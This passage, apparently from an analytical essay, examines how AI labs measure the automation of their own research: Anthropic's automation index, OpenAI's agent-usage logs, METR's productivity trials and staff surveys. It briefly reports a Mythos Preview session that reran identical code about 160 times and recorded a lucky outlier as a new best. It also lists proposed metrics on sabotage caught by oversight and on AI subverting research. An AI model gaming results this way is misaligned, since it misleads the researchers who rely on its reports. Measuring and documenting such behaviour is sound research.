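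The formula for correcting a code classifier also applies here. If the judge correctly identifies 90% of AI-led work and wrongly labels 10% of the rest as AI-led, a measured share of 26% corresponds to a true share of 20%. If it wrongly labels 20% of the rest, the same measured share corresponds to a true share of about 9%.

A constant rate of overrating can't explain the 26%, because the measured share for February was under 1%. A judge that always promoted 10% of ordinary work to AL4 would have reported about 10% for February, even if AI led nothing then. But the error rate could have risen by August, because work that is nearly at AL4 is easier to misjudge than work at AL2, and there was probably much more of it by then.

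Human raters could settle most of this. Anthropic could draw 400 tasks at random and ask the people who did them, along with some researchers from other teams, to assign levels without seeing Claude's. If the human ratings also came to about 26%, the sampling error would be about four percentage points either way. Human raters have biases too, since people may not want to admit that an agent led their project. The raters' disagreements would therefore also be worth publishing.

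Outsiders can't yet do this themselves. Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators who will monitor such metrics. But when METR investigated the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### From under 1% to 26% in six months

The steep rise is the result that forecasters are most likely to use. Epoch AI published the scale only in June, so Anthropic must have rated February's work in retrospect. The early figures therefore depend on the records from those months. If staff kept fewer logs of their agents in February, Claude would have found less evidence of AI leading, and the rise would look steeper than it was. Anthropic could test for this by hiding enough of August's logs from Claude to make them as sparse as February's, then seeing how far the 26% dropped.

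The threshold also makes the change look sudden. Imagine that each piece of work has a precise degree of automation, which the judge rounds to the nearest level, and that these degrees follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. Let the average rise by 0.14 of a level every month, starting from 2.34 in February:

| Month | Average degree of automation | Share at AL4 or above |
|---|---|---|
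| February | 2.34 | 1% |
| April | 2.62 | 4% |
| June | 2.90 | 12% |
| August | 3.18 | 26% |

In this model, 91% of August's work is at AL3 or above and less than half a percent is at AL5, close to what Anthropic reported. The share of work that AI leads grows 26-fold, while the average level rises steadily by less than one level. After another six months at the same pace, AI would lead 85% of the work. Real work may not follow a bell curve, but the published results are at least compatible with Claude's abilities improving steadily, without a sudden jump.

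Evidence from other jobs makes gradual change more plausible. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) used more than 17,000 evaluations by workers to test AI on over 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. They found that AI's abilities improve broadly across tasks, with little sign of sudden surges on a few of them. However, they studied what AI can do, whereas Anthropic's index records what staff let it do, which can change abruptly when a team adopts a new tool.

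A second threshold may apply if the judge gives a whole category a single level. A category of 40 tasks would then count as AL3 when AI led 18 of them and as AL4 when it led 22.

Reporting only the average level would also hide differences between kinds of work. Gao and Huang (2026) broke 1,961 work activities from O*NET into 15,817 small actions and scored how far AI could automate each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, physical work with tools averaged 0.05 and planning and design averaged 0.50, so an overall mean would describe neither group. Anthropic could avoid both problems by publishing the share of work at each of the six levels every month.

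Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% of the work in March 2026 to 26% in August reaches half in January 2027 and all of it in November 2027. A logistic (S-shaped) curve through the same two points reaches half by about October 2026 and 90% around the end of that year.

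Projecting full automation is harder still, because the index contains no work at AL5 and so no trend to extend. The remaining human supervision may also be the hardest part to remove. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down. The index measures how staff work under current policy as well as what Claude can do. For example, a rule requiring a person to approve every training run would keep that task at AL4 or below, however capable the model became.

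### A task list goes out of date

A reader of Redwood Research's blog objects that the fraction of work done by AI is a fairly useless measure, because AI changes which work a company does. Wilmers and colleagues give an example from Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Staff have therefore turned to "meta-work", such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing. Little of that work can have existed before agents did, so a list of the company's work drawn up in 2024 would have left it out.

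Old tasks also disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of memos summarising an experiment's key results, which AI systems may not need if they can share findings in other ways. A fixed list would still include a rating for these memos after people had stopped writing them. Epoch AI adds that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and a list based on human workflows would then miss what mattered.

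Anthropic's July sample was recent when Anthropic rated August's work, but it will soon be out of date if the work keeps changing this fast. Redrawing the sample every few months would keep it current, but part of any change in the index would then come from the new sample. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem when shoppers switch to new products. They compare prices for the old and new baskets over the same period and link the two series. Anthropic could likewise rate one month's work with both the old sample and the new one. If AI led 40% on the old sample and 34% on the new one, readers would know that changing the sample had lowered the index by six points.

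### Over 90% of the code and 26% of the work

The two headline figures are consistent because code is only part of the work, and AI can write code without leading the task the code is for.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people usually decide most of what gets done in a Claude Code session, while Claude mostly decides how to carry it out. All the code from such a session could be AI-written, and the judge might still rate the task AL3 because a person directed it closely. The sessions date from October 2025 to April 2026 and come from users in general, so Anthropic's own staff may now delegate more.

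A hypothetical example shows how the figures could be consistent. Suppose coding makes up 40% of a company's research and development work. AI leads half of the coding, where it writes 98% of the lines, and people closely direct it on the other half, where it writes 85%. If both halves produce the same number of lines, the AI code share is 91.5%. AI also leads a tenth of the remaining 60% of the work, such as routine monitoring. It therefore leads 20% + 6% = 26% of all the work.

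The results match what researchers expected before agents existed. The people Owen interviewed in 2024 thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. In June 2026, Anthropic still reported large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, in engineering as well as in research.

The index's closest counterpart to the AI code share is the share of work at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large chunks of the task. Both are now over 90%, so neither can rise much further. The share of work that AI leads still has most of its range left, so it is more useful for tracking further changes. But it still measures automation, and a task that moves from AL3 to AL4 may take just as long as before.

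## Other records companies could report

The automation index depends on a judge's view of how much AI led each task. AI companies also hold records that need less judgement, such as how long agents run, how staff divide their hours and how they allocate computing power. These records cover some work that never reaches a repository, but they can also change for reasons unrelated to automation.

### How much staff use agents

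Coding tools log when each agent runs and how many tokens it reads and writes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) adds up these logs across the company's research organisation. By mid-August, agents there were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one worked by staff. Before June, agents ran for less total time than staff worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this comes to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, and that it doesn't mean an AI did three days of human research in a day. The total includes agents that other agents start. If OpenAI switched to a model that finished the same tasks in half the time, the ratio would drop from 3.1 to 1.55 although the agents were doing just as much.

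As with code per engineer, a few heavy users can dominate the average, and OpenAI's spending figures show very uneven use. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at the API prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The median researcher used agents only modestly in January, but if that use kept doubling monthly, it would reach about $2.5 million a day within a year, so the growth has to slow down soon.

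Spending probably gives more weight to harder work than running time does, because larger models cost more per token and staff are likely to save them for harder jobs. But spending also depends on prices, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. If the price of a typical job falls by three quarters and staff hand over twice as many jobs, recorded spending halves. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these numbers, and repeats the 3.1 figure in an essay on what businesses can do with its products, as an example of more work becoming worth doing.

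OpenAI also sorted the tokens by type of work, using the six categories of Epoch AI's task list. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August, all categories had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents wrote. This breakdown is more informative than a code count because it includes work that produces no code. However, token counts, like line counts, measure length. A recommendation to cancel a training run may take 50 words and matter more than a 5,000-line tool, so a small share of planning tokens doesn't prove that agents have little influence on plans.

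Two other records in the disclosure are closer to the research itself. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over that time, which would let people run more experiments even without agents. The count also depends on what qualifies as one experiment, since an agent that tries 100 values of a setting may be counted as running 100 experiments or one.

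The other record is the number of requests for help. OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests have risen to match. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. More reliable infrastructure could also reduce requests. The number is still useful evidence because nobody asks fewer questions to look productive, and because OpenAI says that waiting for help had been slowing research.

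OpenAI warns that the amount of code its research teams generate is relatively easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress. The company thinks measures such as how often agents succeed could be more useful, though they are complex to develop and validate.

### How often agents succeed

A coding tool keeps a transcript of each session, with the person's instructions, the agent's actions and the results. Anthropic has a Claude model read these transcripts and decide whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Anthropic reports a success rate of 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On trivial tasks the rate rose only from under 80% in September 2025 to about 90%, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from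 the education company DeepLearning.AI. Most of the recent improvement has therefore been on open-ended tasks, which people used to do themselves.

A success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic judged that 91–92% of its customers' Claude Code sessions at least partly succeeded when the user had at least intermediate expertise in the task. Only 28–33% of these sessions were verified successes, which also required hard evidence such as passing tests or a commit. The transcripts don't show whether people later used the code or threw it away.

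OpenAI's definition differs from both. OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need for them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 80% of the tasks in that group, for example, they succeeded without intervention at fewer than 40%. Anthropic's stricter rule would probably exclude many of the successes that involved intervention, so the two companies' rates are not directly comparable. The interventions are also relevant to OpenAI's announcement that it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days and, by OpenAI's definition, works under human direction.

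OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. If 100 tasks include 48 successes, 12 failures and 40 unclear outcomes, the reported success rate would be 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

A trend in success rates is hard to interpret because staff choose which tasks to give to agents. The rate may rise because people have learned what agents can't do and stopped asking for it. It may also stay flat while agents improve, because people keep trying harder tasks. Sorting tasks by difficulty only partly solves this. METR (2026) adds that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. A company could get a less biased measure by drawing tasks at random from a team's to-do list every month and giving all of them to agents, including those that staff would have kept for themselves.

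Companies can also use transcripts to test models' judgement, which repositories barely capture. Anthropic found 129 moments in sessions from January to March 2026 where a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Because the scores depend on which moments are chosen, the improvement between models is better evidence than the 64%.

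### Time saved on the tasks people hand over

METR's February 2026 analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff tried to turn session records into an estimate of time saved. For each person and day, METR calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI.

METR measured the time a person spent with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents. This method misses long stretches of reading without typing, and it counts a full ten minutes even for a message that took ten seconds.

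A language model read a shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output without AI. METR told the model to ignore failed and abandoned work, the effort of setting up agents, and trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and then fixed. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, with the model usually giving the longer time.

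The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across staff members. The person with the highest factor had at least 2.3 main agents running on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, or it may mostly produce extra work of little value.

METR regards the factors as soft upper bounds on how much more productive the seven people became, and believes the true gains were substantially lower. For example, an engineer might have ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and give an agent the three that suit it best, which then take ten minutes each. The transcripts would show three hours of work done in half an hour, a sixfold saving. But all ten tasks together would take 7.5 hours instead of 10, so the engineer would be only 1.33 times as fast.

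Now suppose the engineer spends another half hour having the agent build a dashboard that would have taken six hours by hand. The transcripts now show nine hours of work done in one hour, so the measured saving rises to ninefold. If the dashboard is worthless, the engineer has worked eight hours in total and produced only the original ten tasks of value, so the real gain falls to 1.25-fold.

In a sample of eight pull requests from one METR staff member, about 47% of the estimated time went to work they wouldn't have done without AI. Several staff members also estimated how much time AI saved them, and all their estimates were lower than the transcript-based figure.

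METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings, for a total uplift of 2.5. This figure treats the day's output as worth the 20 hours it would have taken without AI, so it is an uplift on new tasks. If the researcher also split each day evenly between coding and meetings before AI, the work of one of those earlier days would now take five hours, an uplift of 1.6. The gain in value should lie between the two. The uplift could exceed METR's upper bound if AI helps even more with work that the transcripts don't cover, though METR thinks this is unlikely for its staff.

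### Fourteen metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues from the research organisation GovAI and the University of Oxford proposed a wider set of records. Some measure how far automation has gone, and others measure how fast AI is improving or whether people can still oversee the work.

| Type | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; performance of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance |
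| Surveys | staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | how researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents of AI subverting research |
| Organisation | number of researchers and spread of their performance; distribution of computing power; capital share of spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, computing power and capital share relatively easy for companies to track, since they already keep most of the data. Time allocation would take more effort to track. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so companies might report them only in confidence.

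### Staff time and headcount

A company could record how researchers spend their time by installing software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. The software would separate traditional research activities, such as writing code or designing experiments, from activities that involve AI, such as prompting an agent or checking its work. Chan and colleagues would treat a large shift towards the AI activities as strong evidence of automation.

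Time records would also supply the coding hours missing from repository data. Suppose researchers merge eight times as much code as before. They used to code for 20 hours a week, but now write code by hand for 4 hours and direct or check agents for 12. Coding takes 16 hours instead of 20, so the coding speedup is 8/(16/20) = 10. Without time records, someone might assume the hours hadn't changed and get 8, or count only the 4 hours spent writing code by hand and get 40.

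Software that tracks researchers' time by watching their screens would have to classify what a researcher is doing when four agents are running and the researcher is in a meeting. It would also miss ideas people have away from their desks, and it can't measure whether an hour of checking code is more tiring than an hour of writing it. Time use may change because of new company priorities rather than automation. Tasks that AI has fully taken over drop out of the data, as they do in an index weighted by people's current hours. Many employees will dislike having their screens watched, even if the company publishes only averages.

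Reporting headcount is less intrusive. If a company needed fewer researchers to do the same work, AI might be replacing them. Chan and colleagues would exclude business staff, legal staff, and people who build products on top of existing models, then break the rest down by team. This would solve part of the problem of deciding whom to count when calculating code per engineer.

But headcount can rise during automation. As long as AI can't do everything, the people who do the rest become more valuable, and a company may want more of them. Funding and competition for staff also affect hiring. Chan and colleagues also suggest looking at how much performance varies between staff, because AI tools might widen the gap between people who use them well and those who don't. They list salaries, computing budgets and numbers of commits as possible measures of performance, though commit counts have the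 same faults as other code counts.

### Computing power and spending

Companies track their computing power closely because they have to plan and pay for it. Chan and colleagues want them to report how much of it goes to each stage of training, to experiments, to running models for their own staff (internal inference) and to running models for customers. A growing share for internal inference would suggest that agents are doing more of the research. Comparing internal inference with customers' use helps separate automation from the company's general growth.

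In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the results, so a company could count the computing power used to generate the attempts as either training or inference. The share used for internal inference also doesn't account for changes in efficiency. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a company's own chips improved at the same rate, each unit of computing power would support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, and a constant share for internal inference would not show that increase.

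Security rules can also change how a company divides computing power between models. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI tightened its internal security because of preliminary evidence of hacking ability in its Astra models. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra's share fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total hardly changed. Someone who saw only the shares might have concluded that OpenAI had changed its research plans.

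The capital share reduces the accounts to a single number:

capital share = computing costs for research and development / total research and development spending.

The total includes staff, computing power and everything else. The share should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do, because the company then pays for chips instead of salaries. However, most of the computing bill may come from training and experiments, which need chips whoever designs them. Take an invented company with 1,000 researchers that spends $2 billion a year on computing power for research and $1 billion on staff and other costs:

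| What happens | Computing power | Staff and other costs | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 billion | $1 billion | 67% |
| It buys chips for a larger training run | $5 billion | $1 billion | 83% |
| Every researcher starts using $600 of agents a day | $2.15 billion | $1 billion | 68% |
| Computing prices halve | $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |

In the second row, the capital share rises by 16 percentage points, although everyone works as before. In the third row, every researcher starts using agents on the scale of OpenAI's median user, 250 days a year, but the share rises by less than 2 points. Anyone who saw only the percentage would read the fourth row as a decline in automation.

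Actual computing budgets are growing fast enough for this to matter. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's Josh You puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they can't be used to calculate Anthropic's capital share. But if the invented company's computing costs grew 3.8-fold, as Anthropic's did, and its other costs doubled, its capital share would rise from 67% to 79% without any change in automation.

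Chan and colleagues recognise that larger training runs, chip prices and waste can all change the capital share. They suggest reading the share together with the distribution of computing power, to separate spending on training from inference. A simpler measure might be spending on internal agents divided by spending on researchers' pay. Larger training runs wouldn't affect that ratio, but falling prices still would.

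### What agents may do without approval

A permission list sets out which actions agents may take and how much human review each one needs. It might cover changing production code, starting a training run, releasing a model or opening sensitive data. Research is probably more automated at a company that lets agents start large training runs on their own than at one where a person has to approve every run. Repositories don't contain this information, since a merged change looks much the same whether someone studied it or approved it without reading it.

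Written rules can differ from practice if managers grant exceptions freely or people approve everything without reading it. To help show whether this happens, a company could also publish how often staff refuse requests and how long they take to decide. Permissions can also be ambiguous in scope, since "may edit code with approval" could mean one approval per line or one for a week's work. And a company can change its list of permissions overnight after an incident, even though its agents' capabilities haven't changed.

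### Which records add to repository data

Several measures of agent activity and output can rise because of the same unused work, so when they rise together they aren't independent evidence that research is going faster. Suppose an agent spends a night building a dashboard that nobody ever opens. The company's merged lines, agent-hours, tokens and spending at API prices all go up. A judge of session success will probably count the dashboard as a success, because the agent did what the person asked. An estimate made with METR's method will include the days a person would have needed to build it. The measures are also correlated in ordinary use. For one METR staff member, lines committed explained about 46% of the day-to-day variation in the judge's time estimates.

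Records of how people spend their time are more useful additions, because they supply the hours missing from a code count and would show whether researchers had simply swapped writing code for checking it. Interventions and requests for help show where people are still needed. A headcount of researchers corrects the denominator, and permission lists cover decisions that leave little or no code. The split between internal and external inference is useful mainly for showing whether agent use is growing faster than the business. The capital share adds little unless the company reports agents separately from training.

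All of these could still miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human bottleneck, such as setting research directions, could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Such an activity may take up very few of the hours, tokens and dollars.

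## Whether faster coding makes research faster

The three views predict different effects on research when people write far more code. Kwa assumes that researchers write eight times as much code because it is worth writing, so taking away their AI tools should cut their research output by more than half. People who distrust code counts expect a much smaller loss. They would predict that AI speeds up fixed tasks modestly and that researchers spend much of the time they save checking and repairing code. People who would rather rate the work infer little from the amount of code. They expect research to speed up when AI removes whatever is holding it up, which may be the difficulty of choosing the next experiment or the wait for computing power.

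### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

AI slowed developers down in the best-known experiment on AI and programming speed, the METR trial behind Kwa's verbosity factor. METR ran the trial with 16 developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

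Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When METR allowed AI, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR compared the total time per task, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. Because developers defined the tasks in advance, they could not look more productive by writing more lines of code.

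Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts did worse, as 34 economists predicted a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers' error was specific to the effect of AI, since their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

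Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Inexperience with Cursor seems to matter less, since the 44% of developers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the others.

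Counting code in the repository would have made the developers look faster. With a verbosity factor of 1.83, they wrote about 1.5 times as much code per hour but finished 16% fewer tasks per hour.

The result is weak evidence about how today's agents affect developers' speed, because they are far better than the tools in the trial. In 2025, Becker and colleagues warned that more reliable models could speed up the same developers, and that AI might already help a lot with small new projects or unfamiliar code. At an AI company, a script for a single experiment resembles a small new project, while the system that trains the main models is more like the projects in the trial. The trial's finding that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower has held up best.

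### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025. The data covered 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

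METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because the study missed the developers and tasks that would have gained the most from AI. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Participants who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long each task took.

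This kind of selection can hide a large gain. Suppose the missing tasks would take a fifth of a developer's time without AI, and AI makes them ten times faster, as in the two-hour example. If AI cuts the time spent on everything else by 18%, total time falls by 32%, so the developer works 1.5 times as fast, not the 1.2 times calculated without the missing tasks.

Reanalysing the data can't recover the missing tasks, but it can show how much the gain varied among the rest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speedup across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Developers seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up. No later randomised trial of similar size seems to have replaced this one.

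Kwa treats the difficulty of running the trial as a sign that AI now speeds people up a lot. The difficulty is some evidence of that, but people may also refuse to work without AI because they find working with it more pleasant. In the first trial, some developers said AI made work take less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterwards even though tasks had taken longer with AI.

### What staff say about their own productivity

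Because these experiments are so hard to run, much of the evidence from inside AI companies consists of people's estimates of their own productivity. Differences in the questions they were asked can explain some of the variation in their answers.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Anthropic staff | Early 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Productivity gain from the model | Median 2x, range 1.3x to 8x |
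| 130 Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | Output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway | Median about 4x |
| 349 technical workers at various employers | February–April 2026 | How much longer their tasks would take without AI | Median 3x |
| The same 349 | February–April 2026 | Value of their work with AI compared with no AI (three questions) | Medians 1.4x to 2x |

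Anthropic also surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in 2025, recruiting them through internal channels and direct outreach. In the *Claude at Work Survey*, it asked how Claude affected their productivity and offered answer ranges such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". Respondents could not indicate whether "more done" meant more tasks, more code or more progress.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 people to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR objected to the small sample, the survey's framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

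The March poll had a larger sample, and its question was better because it told people to keep their usual projects in mind. METR describes it as a Slack poll. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than 4x, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact definition, but it finds large gains plausible. In a separate Anthropic survey of 18 staff, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. The two results are compatible if AI does some parts of the job extremely fast and others badly.

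METR published its own survey in May 2026. Just over a third of respondents were academics and PhD students, a quarter were software engineers and a fifth were researchers. Most of the others were founders or managers. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed replied, so the sample may lean towards people with strong opinions about AI. METR asked three questions about value. The first was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The third was what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. METR expected answers to the first and third questions to roughly match, but they didn't, so some of the spread between 1.4x and 2x probably comes from difficulty with the questions.

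METR also has reasons to think the answers are too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Looking back, the median respondent estimated a 1.3x gain for March 2025, but METR's trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results can be right, but the trial is still a reason not to take the 1.3x estimate at face value.

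### Why people gain more speed than value

People who can do something four times as fast usually do more of it, and the extra work tends to be worth less. For example, a researcher who used to spend an afternoon analysing one training run might use AI to analyse four in the same time. If each analysis is half as useful as the one before, the afternoon's value rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 1.9. The researcher could then correctly report a 4x speedup even though the value of the afternoon's work rose only about 1.9x.

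Speed can also understate the gain when AI lets people do more valuable work than they could before. METR expects speed to overstate the gain more often, and its respondents' answers fit that expectation.

Anthropic's wording should remove part of the problem, but people can interpret "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless" loosely. Someone who would have worked on the same project anyway may still have run ten times as many analyses as they otherwise would have.

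### Was the gain at Anthropic nearer 1.5 or 4?

Ryan Greenblatt doesn't believe the fourfold figure. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he considers what would follow if it literally meant a serial labour acceleration of 4. Serial labour acceleration is his term for what Kwa calls researcher uplift, so it covers thinking and meetings as well as coding. His best guess for Mythos Preview is about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he stresses that both estimates are imprecise.

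He argues partly that a true figure of 4 would be surprising, because it would move his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3. A claim with such large consequences needs good evidence, and when he wrote, Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. He also thinks reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would put the acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4.

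Respondents may have estimated the uplift on new tasks, which tends to be higher than the gain in value. People with a new tool may also think first of the tasks it has sped up and forget the tasks that now fill most of their day.

It doesn't take extreme corrections to get from 4x to Greenblatt's range. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, 4x becomes 2.7x. In METR's survey, the median speed gain was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median value gains, and dividing 2.7x by that ratio leaves 1.3x to 1.8x. This second correction is probably too large, because Anthropic's question already excluded some of the work that people do only because of AI. The first correction is based on 16 developers using early-2025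 tools and may not apply to people who use agents all day.

The strongest evidence against Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 is code output, from which Kwa gets an uplift of about 2.5x for the second quarter of 2026 without relying on self-reported productivity. Greenblatt was writing about the period when staff first had Mythos Preview, so the first-quarter code multiple of 5.8 is a fairer comparison. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, with coding at half of working time, that multiple implies an uplift of 2.4. The uplift would fall to 1.55 if useful code rose only 2.4-fold. A verbosity factor of 1.83 would reduce 5.8 to 3.2, and then about a quarter of the remaining code would have to be worthless. The model also gives 1.55 with the full 5.8 if researchers used to spend only a quarter of their time coding. Neither assumption seems far-fetched, so the code data doesn't rule out Greenblatt's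 estimate.

Estimates of the overall effect on AI progress fit Greenblatt's view slightly better. By his formula, an uplift of 1.55 makes AI progress about 18% faster. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that coding models gave perhaps a 15–20% total speedup, though this was before the release of Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress a lot.

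The uplift in spring 2026 seems more likely to have been between 1.5 and 2.5 than 4. Staff now use better models, so the current figure could be higher.

### What slows research once coding is fast

More code takes longer to review. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' changes would need 40 hours to read eight times as much code at the same pace. Human review did become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the wider software industry has had similar trouble. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on programming mostly by instructing an AI, cites records from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers had kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

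Researchers have to check a model's factual claims and experimental results as well as its code. In the system card that accompanied the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a session in which the model wrote a technical tutorial. The user caught four factual errors, and still found mistakes after twice asking the model to check its facts. In another session, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one such outlier as a new best. A researcher who trusted that record would have mistaken noise for an improvement, and a company that counted experiments would have included all of these runs.

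In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Choosing what to do next becomes harder too. Anthropic reports an explosion of new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than the company has the capacity to pursue. Faster coding still helps if people can pick out the good ones. Suppose a team has enough computing power for ten full-size experiments a month. It used to have ten candidates and ran them all. With agents it can prepare 80, try each at a small scale, and run the ten that look best. Experiments are worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If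 the small trials have a correlation of 0.5 with the results at full size, the chosen ten will be worth about 1.8 each on average. If the correlation is zero, they will average 1, the same as before the team had agents.

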